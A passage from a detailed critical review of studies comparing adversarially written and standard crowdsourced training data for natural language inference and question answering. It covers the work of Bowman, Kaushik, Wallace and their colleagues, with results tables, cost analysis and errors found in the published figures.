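The gains on the adversarial test sets are much harder to explain away. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER and the adversarial data to RoBERTa's training set, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 53.7% on the whole test set, and from 31.4% to 49.7% on examples from writers who contributed only to the test set. Writer habits may therefore account for a few points, but most of the gain carries over to writers who were not in the training data.

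Another comparison in the paper held the training size fixed and varied the type of adversarial example. Verified examples that had fooled the model were much more useful than unverified ones, and in later rounds, models trained on the unverified ones performed at chance. Accuracy was apparently measured on the adversarial development sets, since no NLI model of this kind performs at chance on SNLI. Those sets contain only verified examples that fooled a model, so the result mainly shows that models do better when trained on the kind of example they are tested on.

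### Reducing artifacts without a model in the loop

One argument for adversarial data is that it has fewer annotation artifacts. If artifacts hold models back, other ways of reducing them should also produce better training data. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested four other ways in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, collecting 8,500 examples with each. They also collected a baseline set of the same size using MultiNLI's procedure.

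- **Baseline:** the writer reads a one-sentence premise and writes one hypothesis for each of the three labels.
- **Paragraph:** the premise is a full paragraph.
- **Edit the premise:** each of the three text boxes already contains a copy of the premise, which the writer edits to fit the label.
- **Edit another sentence:** the boxes contain a different but similar sentence, found by a search program.
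- **Contrast:** the writer sees two similar premises and writes one sentence that is true only of the first, and another that is false only of the first. This gives no neutral examples.

The changes did reduce artifacts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis scored 57.9% on the baseline data, 48.3% on the paragraph data, 45.1% on the data written by editing another sentence, and 40.4% on the data written by editing the premise. Always guessing one label would score about a third. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. In the data written by editing the premise, no negation word was among the strongest cues.

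Bowman and colleagues then measured how useful each set was for training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the set, then fine-tuned copies of that model on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE and averaged the scores. SuperGLUE is a language-understanding benchmark that includes question answering and pronoun resolution. They repeated this with XLNet, another pretrained model. They also tested the NLI models directly on the GLUE diagnostic set, an NLI test written by experts and scored as 100 times the correlation between predicted and correct labels.

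| Training set (8,500 examples) | GLUE diagnostic, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE average, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE average, XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Baseline | 40.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 31.7 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit the premise | 35.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit another sentence | 33.9 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast | – | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| Sample of MultiNLI | 44.6 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
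| Sample of SNLI, MultiNLI and *Adversarial NLI* combined | 39.8 | 70.5 | 67.2 |

All four new protocols did worse than the baseline on every measure in the table. The researchers conclude that the open-ended prompt encourages a kind of creativity that is good for training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Their explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure creativity.

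The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The baseline leads by 1.9 to 3.0 points with RoBERTa, but by only 0.4 to 1.4 with XLNet. About half of the baseline's lead over the paragraph protocol with RoBERTa comes from a single SuperGLUE task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which few of the models beat chance. Results varied little across three restarts, which suggests that training noise is small, but the restarts don't measure how much the results would change with another ten writers.

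The nineteen professional annotators were not randomly assigned to protocols. Each protocol had about ten annotators, and many worked on several protocols in turn. They had received more feedback by the time they reached the later protocols, which Bowman and colleagues describe as a modest bias against the baseline. The baseline still did best, so correcting the bias would probably widen its lead. The conclusion that these protocols don't improve transfer is therefore fairly safe, but the ranking of the four is uncertain.

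### How much this tells us about adversarial data

Bowman and colleagues also report in their abstract that *Adversarial NLI* brought no improvement over their baseline. This is weaker evidence against adversarial writing than it sounds, because they drew their 8,500-example sample from the combined training set of 1.1 million examples, most of them from SNLI and MultiNLI. Only about 15% of the combined set is adversarial, so the sample should contain about 1,250 adversarial examples. Around half of the sample comes from SNLI, whose photo captions may explain why this sample did worse than the MultiNLI one.

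Training on the full combined set gave a SuperGLUE score of 70.4 with RoBERTa, below the baseline's 72.2. With XLNet the score was 68.1, 0.4 above the baseline, but training used about 130 times as many examples. With each model, the combined set scored 0.4 points higher than the full MultiNLI set, which may be due to the extra SNLI data.

Bowman and colleagues showed that removing artifacts doesn't guarantee better training data, which weakens one of the main reasons for expecting adversarial data to help. Their study wasn't a clean test of adversarial writing, though. They measured transfer to other tasks after a second round of fine-tuning, which is a different goal from accuracy on unfamiliar NLI text. But the GLUE diagnostic measures that accuracy more directly, and models trained on the cleaner sets did worse there too.

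Their results also give a rough idea of how much a change of writers and text can matter. The baseline set and the MultiNLI sample are the same size and come from the same protocol, but different people wrote them, about different text. Models trained on the baseline set scored 40.5 on the GLUE diagnostic, compared with 44.6 for those trained on the MultiNLI sample. On MultiNLI's own validation set, which favours the MultiNLI sample, the scores were 81.5% and 87.5%. Results from an adversarial dataset and an older standard one can therefore differ by several points even if adversarial writing has no effect.

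The 87.5% is also a useful comparison for *Adversarial NLI*. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their 163,000 adversarial examples alone and got 86.3% on the same MultiNLI validation set. They stress that this matches BERT trained on 943,000 standard examples, but BERT is a weaker model, and RoBERTa did slightly better than 86.3% with only 8,500 MultiNLI examples. Adversarial data can teach a model most of the ordinary task, but it takes many more examples than standard data from that task.

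### Automatic pairing on an equal budget

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, asked whether people need to write the hypotheses at all. In one alternative, a program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia. In another, it paired an English Wikipedia sentence with the machine translation of a matching sentence in another language. Crowdworkers only had to label these pairs, which cost $0.15 to $0.175 each, compared with $0.30 to $0.40 for each written hypothesis. Unlike the adversarial studies, this one equalized spending within each text source, at $1,791 for each news set and $1,445 for each Wikipedia set. That bought about 3,000 written examples or roughly twice as many labelled pairs.

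Having more automatic pairs didn't make up for their lower quality. After fine-tuning on them and then on five SuperGLUE tasks, RoBERTa scored 3.7 to 5.3 points lower than it did with no NLI training. With written examples, it stayed within half a point of that baseline. Vania and colleagues conclude that written examples are broadly better. The gap in RoBERTa's transfer to other tasks is large enough that differences between workers probably don't explain all of it.

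The evidence from other comparisons is weaker. BERT gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points from every dataset, so it showed no real difference between written and paired examples. Averaged over nine NLI test sets, RoBERTa scored higher with written news examples than with paired ones (56.6% against 52.8%), but about the same with written and paired Wikipedia examples (53.6% and 53.8%).

The automatic pairs also had fewer of the familiar word cues, but they introduced a new cue, word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In the paired news data, entailed hypotheses shared about 47% of their distinct words with the premise, and other hypotheses shared about 22%. In the written news data, the figures were about 24% and 18%. A model trained on the pairs could learn to label any two sentences with many shared words as an entailment.

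## What did the randomized question-answering study find?

The 2021 study by Kaushik and colleagues mainly found that models fine-tuned on adversarial questions scored higher on adversarial test sets than models fine-tuned on standard questions, but lower on most ordinary test sets. Unlike *Beat the AI*, the study used random assignment and had its own standard group. The size of the loss on ordinary tests depended on which adversarial questions the models trained on. RoBERTa trained only on questions that had fooled BERT scored about 6 points of exact match (EM) below its standard-trained counterpart, averaged over twelve test sets. When it was trained on a random selection of the questions the same writers produced, it scored about 1 point below.

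### Writers, passages and budget

The passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Kaushik and colleagues kept 23,100 question-answer pairs whose passage is the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and sampled 10,000 of those passages for the writers. They fine-tuned the two models in the loop, BERT-large and ELECTRA-large, on the same 23,100 pairs. Both models had therefore trained on a search query about each passage the writers saw, but not on questions written by crowdworkers. On Natural Questions validation questions, BERT scored 73.1 EM and ELECTRA 74.2.

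The study used 984 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Of these, 741 wrote questions, split at random between the BERT, ELECTRA and no-model groups. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, five for every passage.

The whole project took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots. Based on the pay rates and the number of successful questions, roughly $27,000 of that went to the writers.

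The study matched the fooled-only, random adversarial and standard sets passage by passage and dropped the passages on which nobody had fooled BERT, which left 11,330 training questions in each set. The same procedure for ELECTRA left 14,556 questions in each of the three sets.

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on every set, ten times each. RoBERTa is the most informative because no writer was trying to fool it. The results below are for questions written to fool BERT, unless the text says they were written to fool ELECTRA.

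### Results on the study's own questions

The researchers held out test questions from each of the three sets. The table gives mean EM, and its last column shows scores on validation questions from the original search-query data.

| Model | Training set (11,330 questions) | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions | Search queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
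| RoBERTa | Standard | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| RoBERTa | Random adversarial | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled-only | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| BERT | Standard | 33.6 | 57.6 | 68.6 | 48.6 |
| BERT | Random adversarial | 37.7 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 46.4 |
| BERT | Fooled-only | 34.4 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 34.5 |

RoBERTa did best on whichever kind of question it had trained on, but BERT didn't. BERT scored 34.4 on questions of the kind that had fooled it after training on such questions, compared with 33.6 after standard training. It also scored 21 points lower on standard questions than it did after standard training.

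Training on standard questions was surprisingly effective at improving BERT's score on the questions that had fooled it. The copy of BERT used to collect those questions scores zero on them by definition. A new copy trained on 11,300 of the original search queries scored only 8.4, so chance differences between training runs explain little of the questions' difficulty. A copy trained on standard questions instead scored 33.6.

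A likely reason is that people who write questions while looking at a passage phrase them differently from people typing into a search engine. BERT had never trained on questions written from a passage. The copy in the loop scored 29.6 on the random adversarial test questions and 32.5 on the standard ones, so questions by people who weren't trying to fool BERT were almost as hard for it. All of these questions came from passages on which at least one adversarial writer had succeeded, so the scores are little guide to the passages that dropped out. They suggest that asking writers to fool the model changed their questions less than one might expect.

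### Results on earlier adversarial test sets

Kaushik and colleagues tested the models on adversarial questions written by other people, using the three sets from *Beat the AI*, whose questions fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. The scores are again mean EM.

| Model | Training set | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
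| RoBERTa | Random adversarial | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled-only | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| BERT | Standard | 30.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| BERT | Random adversarial | 29.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 |
| BERT | Fooled-only | 25.1 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| ELECTRA | Standard | 32.5 | 17.8 | 11.6 |
| ELECTRA | Random adversarial | 34.8 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| ELECTRA | Fooled-only | 29.1 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

RoBERTa gained 6 to 11 points from either kind of adversarial training data. On the test questions that had fooled RoBERTa, the fooled-only set raised its score from 12.8 to 21.9, a large relative gain, though the model still got almost four in five of these questions wrong. The writers had been trying to fool BERT, so what RoBERTa learned from their questions was not specific to BERT. Bartolo and colleagues found the same in 2020, when RoBERTa learned from questions that fooled BiDAF.

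For BERT and ELECTRA, the gains are much smaller and inconsistent. BERT scored 0.6 and 1.9 points higher with fooled-only data than with standard data on two of the test sets, and 5 points lower on the third. Kaushik and colleagues report that ELECTRA did no better on these test sets after training on questions written to fool it than after training on standard ones. Both models seem to learn little from questions chosen because they fail on them. That would fit the suggestion in *Beat the AI* that a model may be too weak to learn from data designed to beat it, but the study doesn't test this explanation against others.

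### Results on twelve other datasets

No one in the study wrote the questions in the twelve MRQA datasets. The table gives RoBERTa's mean exact match (EM) on each dataset after training on 11,330 questions. The last two columns and the bottom row are calculated from the study's figures.

| Test set | Questions | Standard | Fooled-only | Random adversarial | Fooled-only minus standard | Random minus standard |
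| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextbookQA | School science lessons | 35.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 | −10.2 | −5.8 |
| NewsQA | News articles | 44.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | −10.2 | −4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with web pages | 47.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 | −10.0 | −3.7 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 41.1 | 31.4 | 36.7 | −9.7 | −4.4 |
| SearchQA | Quiz-show clues, with search results | 24.9 | 15.3 | 17.0 | −9.6 | −7.9 |
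| SQuAD | Wikipedia paragraphs | 66.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Natural Questions | Search queries | 47.9 | 41.6 | 48.1 | −6.3 | +0.2 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 41.3 | 35.6 | 40.4 | −5.7 | −0.9 |
| Relation Extraction | Single facts, from templates | 72.6 | 67.0 | 71.0 | −5.6 | −1.6 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from two Wikipedia passages | 52.0 | 46.5 | 50.7 | −5.5 | −1.3 |
| RACE | School English exams | 29.5 | 28.2 | 31.6 | −1.3 | +2.1 |
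| DROP | Counting and comparing quantities | 24.4 | 34.1 | 38.1 | +9.7 | +13.7 |
| Average | | 43.9 | 38.0 | 42.6 | −5.9 | −1.3 |

The model trained on the fooled-only set scores lower than the one trained on the standard set on eleven of the twelve test sets, by about 10 points on five of them. The model trained on the random adversarial set scores lower than the standard one on nine, mostly by smaller margins.

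The five largest losses from fooled-only data are all on text from outside Wikipedia (textbooks, news, web pages, film plots and search results). The random adversarial set follows a similar pattern, trailing the standard set by an average of 0.9 points on the four Wikipedia datasets other than DROP (SQuAD, Natural Questions, Relation Extraction and HotpotQA) and by 3.6 points on the other seven. This grouping of the eleven datasets was made after the fact, and RACE and BioASQ don't fit it well. Still, there's no sign here that adversarial data helps most when the test is unlike the training data, as had been hoped.

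The random and standard sets tie only on Natural Questions. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the passages for both sets came from Natural Questions, which may be why. They describe adversarial and standard data as generally comparable on this test, but for RoBERTa this is true only of the random set, since the fooled-only set is 6.3 points behind.

BERT and ELECTRA show the same pattern. BERT did worse with both kinds of adversarial data than with standard data on all twelve test sets, including DROP, losing an average of 9.8 points with the fooled-only set and 3.0 with the random one. ELECTRA's average losses were 6.4 and 1.4 points, and it did better with adversarial data only on DROP.

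Kaushik and colleagues report that BERT did significantly better with standard data, at the 5% level, on nine test sets. The three exceptions are DROP, Relation Extraction and Natural Questions. On the last two, standard data beat the fooled-only set by more than 11 points, so a test set apparently counted only if standard data also beat the random set. By the same criterion, standard data was significantly better on nine test sets for RoBERTa and five for ELECTRA. These tests don't account for variation between groups of writers, but nine results in the same direction for each of two models are hard to attribute to chance.

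### DROP

DROP is the clear exception, and RoBERTa's gain on it is the largest in the table. Because DROP's question writers worked adversarially, it arguably belongs with the *Beat the AI* test sets. Without DROP, RoBERTa loses an average of 7.3 points with the fooled-only set and 2.6 with the random one. These figures are probably a better guide to performance on ordinary test sets.

The gain also depends on an unusually low baseline. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on DROP after training on the new standard questions, but 34.7 after training on an equal number of the original search queries. Against that higher score, the fooled-only set brought no gain (34.1) and the random adversarial set brought 3.4 points (38.1). The new standard questions seem to have made RoBERTa worse at DROP than existing data would have, while the adversarial questions did not. At least in the group that wrote against BERT,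 the adversarial questions were somewhat more often about numbers, as DROP questions are.

### Trying to fool the model, and succeeding

All three models scored higher on all twelve MRQA test sets when trained on the random adversarial set than when trained on the fooled-only set. The average advantage was 4.6 points for RoBERTa, 6.7 for BERT and 5.0 for ELECTRA (calculated from the same table). So collectors lose useful training data when they discard every question the model answers correctly, as the *Beat the AI* protocol requires.

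Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the adversarial process explains their results better than success at fooling the model does. They are right about the gains on adversarial test sets. Training on the random set raised RoBERTa's scores on the *Beat the AI* questions by 8 to 11 points, and training on the fooled-only set did about as well (between 1.7 points worse and 0.6 better). Even the questions that failed to fool BERT helped prepare RoBERTa for other people's adversarial questions.

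On the MRQA test sets, however, RoBERTa lost an average of 5.9 points when trained on the fooled-only set. Asking writers to fool the model accounted for 1.3 points of that loss, and keeping only the questions that did accounted for 4.6. The split was 3.0 and 6.7 for BERT, and 1.4 and 5.0 for ELECTRA. Most of the loss therefore came from the selection. Its real share is probably larger still, because the random set also drew mainly on passages where BERT did badly.

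Selecting only the questions that fool BERT could do harm, and one way is by concentrating wrong labels. If 5 of every 100 adversarial questions had a wrong answer marked and BERT "failed" on all five, wrong labels would make up 19% of the roughly 27 questions that fooled BERT, compared with 5% of all 100. The checks would catch some of these, but a writer who got 15% wrong was below the 20% threshold for discarding work, so most of that writer's bad questions would remain. The study gives no error rate for each set, so the actual effect of bad labels is unknown.

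### Adding the new questions to existing data

Few developers who already had 23,100 questions would train on 11,330 new ones alone, so Kaushik and colleagues also trained each model on the 23,100 original search queries plus one of the new sets. The table gives RoBERTa's EM averaged over test sets, computed from the study's figures. The first four rows are for training on about 11,300 questions, the fifth for 23,100 and the last three for 34,400.

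| RoBERTa's training set | Average over the 12 MRQA test sets | Average over the 3 *Beat the AI* test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the original data | 44.3 | 24.4 |
| Standard | 43.9 | 24.3 |
| Random adversarial | 42.6 | 33.5 |
| Fooled-only | 38.0 | 32.8 |
| All original data | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Original + standard | 47.7 | 28.7 |
| Original + random adversarial | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Original + fooled-only | 42.2 | 36.9 |

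When the training data included the original data, RoBERTa scored 0.7 points lower on the MRQA test sets with random adversarial questions than with standard ones, but 8.3 points higher on the adversarial test sets. That is worthwhile for someone who expects users to try to trip the model up. Without DROP, the MRQA gap grows to 1.3 points. Standard questions gave better results on nine of the twelve MRQA test sets, including SearchQA (by 5.4 points) and Relation Extraction (3.3). Random adversarial questions gave better results on DROP (by 6.3 points), BioASQ (2.6) and RACE (0.7). BERT scored an average of 1.8 points lower on MRQA with random adversarial questions than with standard ones.

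Adding the fooled-only questions to the original data lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.4 points, and the model did worse on ten of the twelve test sets. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored no lower on SQuAD when it was trained on all of SQuAD plus questions that had fooled a model. But ordinary data outnumbered adversarial questions by almost nine to one in that study, compared with only two to one in the randomized study, and its test came from the same source as most of the training data. When Kaushik and colleagues tested on search queries, the source of most of their combined training data, RoBERTa likewise scored almost the same with any of the three additions (between 72.6 and 73.0). A model can therefore keep its score on familiar questions while getting worse on unfamiliar ones.

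New data of any kind helped RoBERTa little. Adding 11,330 standard questions raised its MRQA average by only 1.1 points. On SearchQA, every addition lowered its score, from 39.7 with the original data alone to 36.0 with standard questions added, 30.6 with random adversarial ones and 28.2 with fooled-only ones. BERT gained much more, rising from 20.2 to 35.4 with standard questions. The scores for the original data alone have no reported spread, so they may come from a single run and are less certain than the rest.

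### Cost

The set made up only of questions that fooled BERT did worst and was also the most expensive. Each of its questions cost between four and five times as much as a standard one. When a set kept every question the adversarial writers produced, the cost was about $0.19 per question, compared with $0.15 for a standard one.

Equal spending would therefore have favoured standard data even more. As a rough guide, RoBERTa's MRQA average in the table above rose by 2.3 points when the original data doubled, and the budget for the fooled-only set would have paid for more than two doublings of the standard set. The gain per doubling probably shrinks, but even a point or two would widen a gap that was already 5.9 points. The random adversarial set would trail the standard set by only slightly more at equal spending than at equal size.

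### Errors in the published figures

The figures above come from the preprint that Kaushik and colleagues posted in June 2021. They published the study that August, with the same abstract, in the proceedings of ACL-IJCNLP, a computational linguistics conference. Some of the preprint's figures can't be right.

The clearest problem is in ELECTRA's results. After training on the original data plus the fooled-only set, ELECTRA's mean EM matches BERT's to a tenth of a point on ten of the twelve MRQA test sets. The scores differ by 0.1 on an eleventh, and by much only on Natural Questions (45.4 for ELECTRA, 39.9 for BERT). After training on the original data plus the standard set, five of the twelve scores are also identical, including their standard deviations. Two models with different pretraining would not agree this closely. Someone probably copied BERT's numbers into ELECTRA's rows, so ELECTRA's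 results with the original data added are best ignored.

ELECTRA's scores after training on the new questions alone differ from BERT's throughout, so the averages quoted for them are probably sound. However, ELECTRA's F1 of 60.7 on TriviaQA looks like a typo, because its EM is 29.0 and the other models' F1 on that test is about 11 points above their EM. RoBERTa's rows show no such repetition, which is another reason to rely on them most.

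Some figures in the text also differ from those in the tables. Kaushik and colleagues write that RoBERTa scores 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 EM points higher with fooled-only data than with standard data on the *Beat the AI* questions that fooled RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF, respectively. Their table gives 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3. The figures in the text exactly match the comparison in which both training sets also include the original data, so the researchers probably read them off the wrong rows. They also write that standard data was more than 10 points better for BERT on six of the nine test sets with a significant difference. Their table shows five, or seven if all twelve test sets are counted.

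None of this changes the direction of any result. The researchers released the questions, so anyone could retrain the models and check.

### Limits of the study

Random assignment makes this the best evidence on extractive question answering from its period, but it covers only one data collection from one pool of American workers. The quality check may have removed more writers from one group than from another, and the study doesn't report how many were removed from each.

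Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Kaushik and colleagues chose these openings because they usually give an overview, with plenty of material for factual questions. These short overviews leave less room for questions that require following an argument or a sequence of events, so a writer who wants to fool a model may have to resort to tricks. The researchers would like to study passage length, the difficulty of the subject and the incentive structure next, among other factors.

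They also propose that adversarial writers instead edit an existing question until the model fails. This should keep the data closer to ordinary questions, because the writers no longer choose what to ask about. Earlier work by Bowman and colleagues gives reason for caution, since their editing protocols for natural language inference produced worse training data than free writing. However, the writers in Bowman and colleagues' study were editing sentences to fit a label and had no model to fool.

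BERT and ELECTRA stayed the same throughout data collection, so a trick that earned workers a bonus at the start still earned one at the end.

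## Does adversarial collection win if it runs for many rounds?

In a study posted in October 2021 and published in May 2022, Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in the loop after every round to stop writers from reusing the same tricks. After 20 rounds of collecting NLI data, a RoBERTa model trained on this adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on standard data, on a test set that experts wrote without a model in the loop.

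That is the best result for adversarial data in any controlled comparison so far, but the test hypotheses were about the same ten paragraphs as the training hypotheses, and the advantage disappeared on two tests with other premises. Dynamic data also cost about twice as much per example.

### Three groups and ten paragraphs

In each round, three separate groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 hypotheses about ten premise paragraphs:

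- The standard group wrote with no model.
- The fixed-model group tried to fool a model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- The dynamic group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round.

The model in the loop began as a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, according to *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022), a talk by one of the study's four researchers. It was therefore already good at ordinary NLI, and the experiment measured what a few thousand more examples could add.

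Over 20 rounds, each group wrote 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues collected only five questions per passage from each of their groups. Kiela gives four reasons for using so few paragraphs: the team could run many rounds, had some hope of reaching the point where more data stops helping, could still cover a broad range of phenomena, and could write a test set that covered them too. Because the study used only ten paragraphs, its results provide little evidence about other paragraphs.

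Other workers checked the label of every hypothesis. They rejected about 30% of the standard hypotheses, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one. The dynamic group therefore had the smallest training set, but it still produced the best model.

### Whether chance decided who wrote what

Wallace and colleagues don't report assigning workers at random, so different kinds of people may have ended up in different groups. For example, a worker who enjoys puzzles might stay with the adversarial task for many rounds, while one who wants quick, predictable pay might leave.

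Differences between workers probably affected the results, since the researchers attributed swings in how often workers fooled the fixed model to those differences. Each group also produced only one sequence of 20 rounds, so it is unknown how much the final accuracy would vary if three new groups of workers repeated the process.

Worker quality would have to differ quite a lot to explain a 26% difference in errors. The smaller differences between the two adversarial groups are easier to doubt.

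### A test that experts wrote

After the label checks, the researchers' own test set had 979 examples, or about 98 per paragraph. People scored 93.2% on them.

The researchers wanted the test to cover a wide range of NLI phenomena, such as reasoning about numbers, negation or time, though nobody selected its examples for being hard for RoBERTa. Training data with broad coverage has an advantage on such a test. If dynamic collection makes workers look for new kinds of difficulty, this test is a favourable place to see the benefit. A sample of the statements that people ordinarily make about a paragraph would contain far more easy examples, and the gap between the groups might be smaller there.

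### The first four rounds and the last

Standard data was ahead for the first four rounds, then dynamic data overtook it. By round 20, the dynamic model reached 84.4% accuracy. If that is 26% fewer errors than with standard data, the standard model's accuracy was about 79%. The dynamic model got about 153 test examples wrong, and the standard model about 206.

With 979 examples, the difference between two models' accuracies has a standard error of about 1.7 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to fail on the same examples, as models usually do. A difference of about 5.5 points is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular test examples the researchers wrote. The dynamic model also closed a bit over a third of the accuracy gap between the standard model and people.

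Standard data's early lead could explain some of the disappointing results before this study. *Adversarial NLI* had three rounds, and Kaushik and colleagues had only one. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after three rounds, they would have reported that standard data was better. They attribute the early lead to each round covering only a few phenomena, so it takes many rounds to cover most of those that matter for the task. Early adversarial examples are concentrated on a few weaknesses, while standard examples are spread over the ordinary cases.

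However, the number of examples grew with the number of rounds. After round 4, each group had only about 1,400 to 1,500 checked examples, so dynamic data may need enough examples, rather than enough rounds, to do better. Separating the two effects would require collecting the same 11,000 hypotheses in, say, 4 rounds of 2,750 and comparing the result with 20 rounds of 550.

### A different model, and a fixed opponent

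To check whether data written against RoBERTa helps only RoBERTa, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, which has a different architecture, on each group's data. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Training data | ALBERT's accuracy | Errors on 979 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 83.1 | about 165 |
| Written against a fixed model | 84.6 | about 151 |
| Written against a retrained model | 85.8 | about 139 |

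The order is what the researchers expected, and it is good evidence that some of the benefit isn't specific to RoBERTa. But dynamic data raised ALBERT's score by 2.7 points, about half of RoBERTa's gain of roughly 5.5, and cut its errors by 16% instead of 26%. Some of RoBERTa's gain probably came from examples that targeted its particular weaknesses. ALBERT also had less room to improve, since it scored about 4 points higher than RoBERTa when both were trained on standard data alone. Switching models therefore helped nearly as much as switching to the more expensive data.

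Of ALBERT's 2.7-point gain, 1.5 points came from writing examples against a model that never changed, and the other 1.2 came from retraining the model in the loop. Those 1.2 points are about 12 test examples, which is less than one standard error if the models' mistakes are unrelated. Retraining the model plausibly helps, but the evidence for this is weak, at least for ALBERT.

This slightly weakens the explanation based on many rounds. The fixed-model group also wrote for 20 rounds, and its writers could have used the same trick throughout, yet their data still beat standard data. One possible reason is that the ten paragraphs forced some variety, since every writer worked with the same few texts and could apply one trick to each in a limited number of ways. In a collection with 10,000 passages, like the one in the randomized study, writers could apply the same trick to a new passage each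 time.

### New hypotheses about familiar paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two existing datasets with other premises. These were "mismatched" MultiNLI, which covers genres not in MultiNLI's training data, and HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap. A HANS-style example pairs the premise "The judge near the lawyer slept" with the hypothesis "The lawyer slept". The hypothesis doesn't follow, even though all its words appear in the premise in the same order.

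None of the three groups had an advantage on either test. The 26% therefore measures improvement on new hypotheses about paragraphs the model saw in training, and there is no sign that it carries over to other text.

The MultiNLI result is weak evidence against adversarial data. The starting model had already trained on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI examples, so 7,000 more of any kind could hardly change its score. In *Adversarial NLI*, swapping in 163,000 adversarial examples moved RoBERTa's MultiNLI accuracy by half a point at most. HANS is more informative because it targets a shortcut, and adversarial writing is supposed to break shortcuts. Nie and colleagues had also seen no improvement on examples with high word overlap.

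The dynamic data at least did not clearly hurt performance on other people's datasets, whereas the fooled-only questions in the randomized study did. This may be because the researchers kept valid examples whether or not they fooled the model, or because 7,000 examples were too few to undo what the starting model had learned.

A model could score higher on the expert test by getting better at inference in general, for example at working out how many years lie between two dates, or by learning the ten paragraphs. Suppose one paragraph reports that a railway closed in 1964 and reopened in 1989. After training on about 700 checked hypotheses about that paragraph, the model has probably seen statements about the closure, the 25-year gap and whether someone could have taken the train in 1970. An expert's new hypothesis is then likely to be a variation on one the model has already seen.

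Adversarial writers might cover a paragraph more thoroughly because the obvious statements rarely fool the model. That would raise scores on the expert test without making the model better on new paragraphs. The null results fit this explanation, but they can't establish it, because they come from only two tests, one of which had little room to show a difference.

Someone could test this by training on the data for eight of the paragraphs, testing on the expert examples for the other two, and repeating this with different pairs held out. If dynamic data still wins, the model has learned something that carries over to new paragraphs. The data is public on Hugging Face as *dadc-limit-nli*, which has one file for each group, with round numbers, and the expert test set.

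### The same comparison at equal spending

Wallace and colleagues estimate that adversarial examples cost about twice as much as standard ones, so a budget for 20 dynamic rounds would cover about 40 standard rounds. The standard group stopped at 20, so the closest available equal-budget comparison is between dynamic data after round 10 (about 3,450 checked examples) and standard data after round 20 (7,684).

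The paper plots accuracy for each round but prints no value for round 10. At round 20, the error rate was about 21% with standard data and 15.6% with dynamic data. On equal spending, dynamic data was already ahead at round 10 if its error rate was below 21% by then, which is true unless the last ten rounds removed more than 26% of the errors left at round 10.

Removing that many errors would be a lot to expect from doubling standard data. RoBERTa's error rate on MultiNLI was 12.5% after training on 8,500 MultiNLI examples (in the study by Bowman and colleagues) and 9.2% after training on all 943,000 examples of SNLI and MultiNLI (in *Adversarial NLI*). So a 26% cut in errors took about 110 times as much data, or nearly seven doublings. The two figures come from different teams, and half of the larger set is photo captions, so this is only a rough guide.

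Accuracy should rise faster with dynamic data than with standard data, because each round targets the current model's mistakes. Dynamic data was behind standard data at round 4 and more than 5 points ahead at round 20. If the error rate of the model trained on dynamic data fell by the same proportion with each doubling of the data, dynamic data at round 10 would beat standard data at round 20 as long as its accuracy at round 4 was above roughly 69%. That seems likely for a model that had already trained on around a million NLI examples, but it isn't certain because the expert test was hard.

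Dynamic data therefore probably still leads at equal spending, but by much less than 26%. For small budgets, standard data is the better choice. It was ahead for the first four rounds at equal numbers, and four dynamic rounds cost as much as eight standard ones. Unless results with standard data got worse as more was added, it must stay ahead until the budget reaches at least eight standard rounds, or 4,400 hypotheses.

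"Twice as much" may be too low an estimate of the cost per usable example. If the estimate is per written example, the dynamic group's higher rejection rate raises the cost per usable example to about 2.2 times the standard one. Running 20 rounds in sequence also takes more calendar time, since each round must wait for the previous one's checks and retraining. Kiela asks in his talk why anyone would still collect data the traditional way if dynamic adversarial collection gives better data faster. The NLI study supports the claim that the data is better, on its own test set, but not the claim that collection is faster.

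Another limitation is the density of the data. At 1,100 hypotheses per passage, covering the 10,000 passages in the randomized study would take 11 million hypotheses. A realistic project would have to collect far fewer per passage, and whether dynamic data still wins at, say, ten is an open question.

### How the written examples differed

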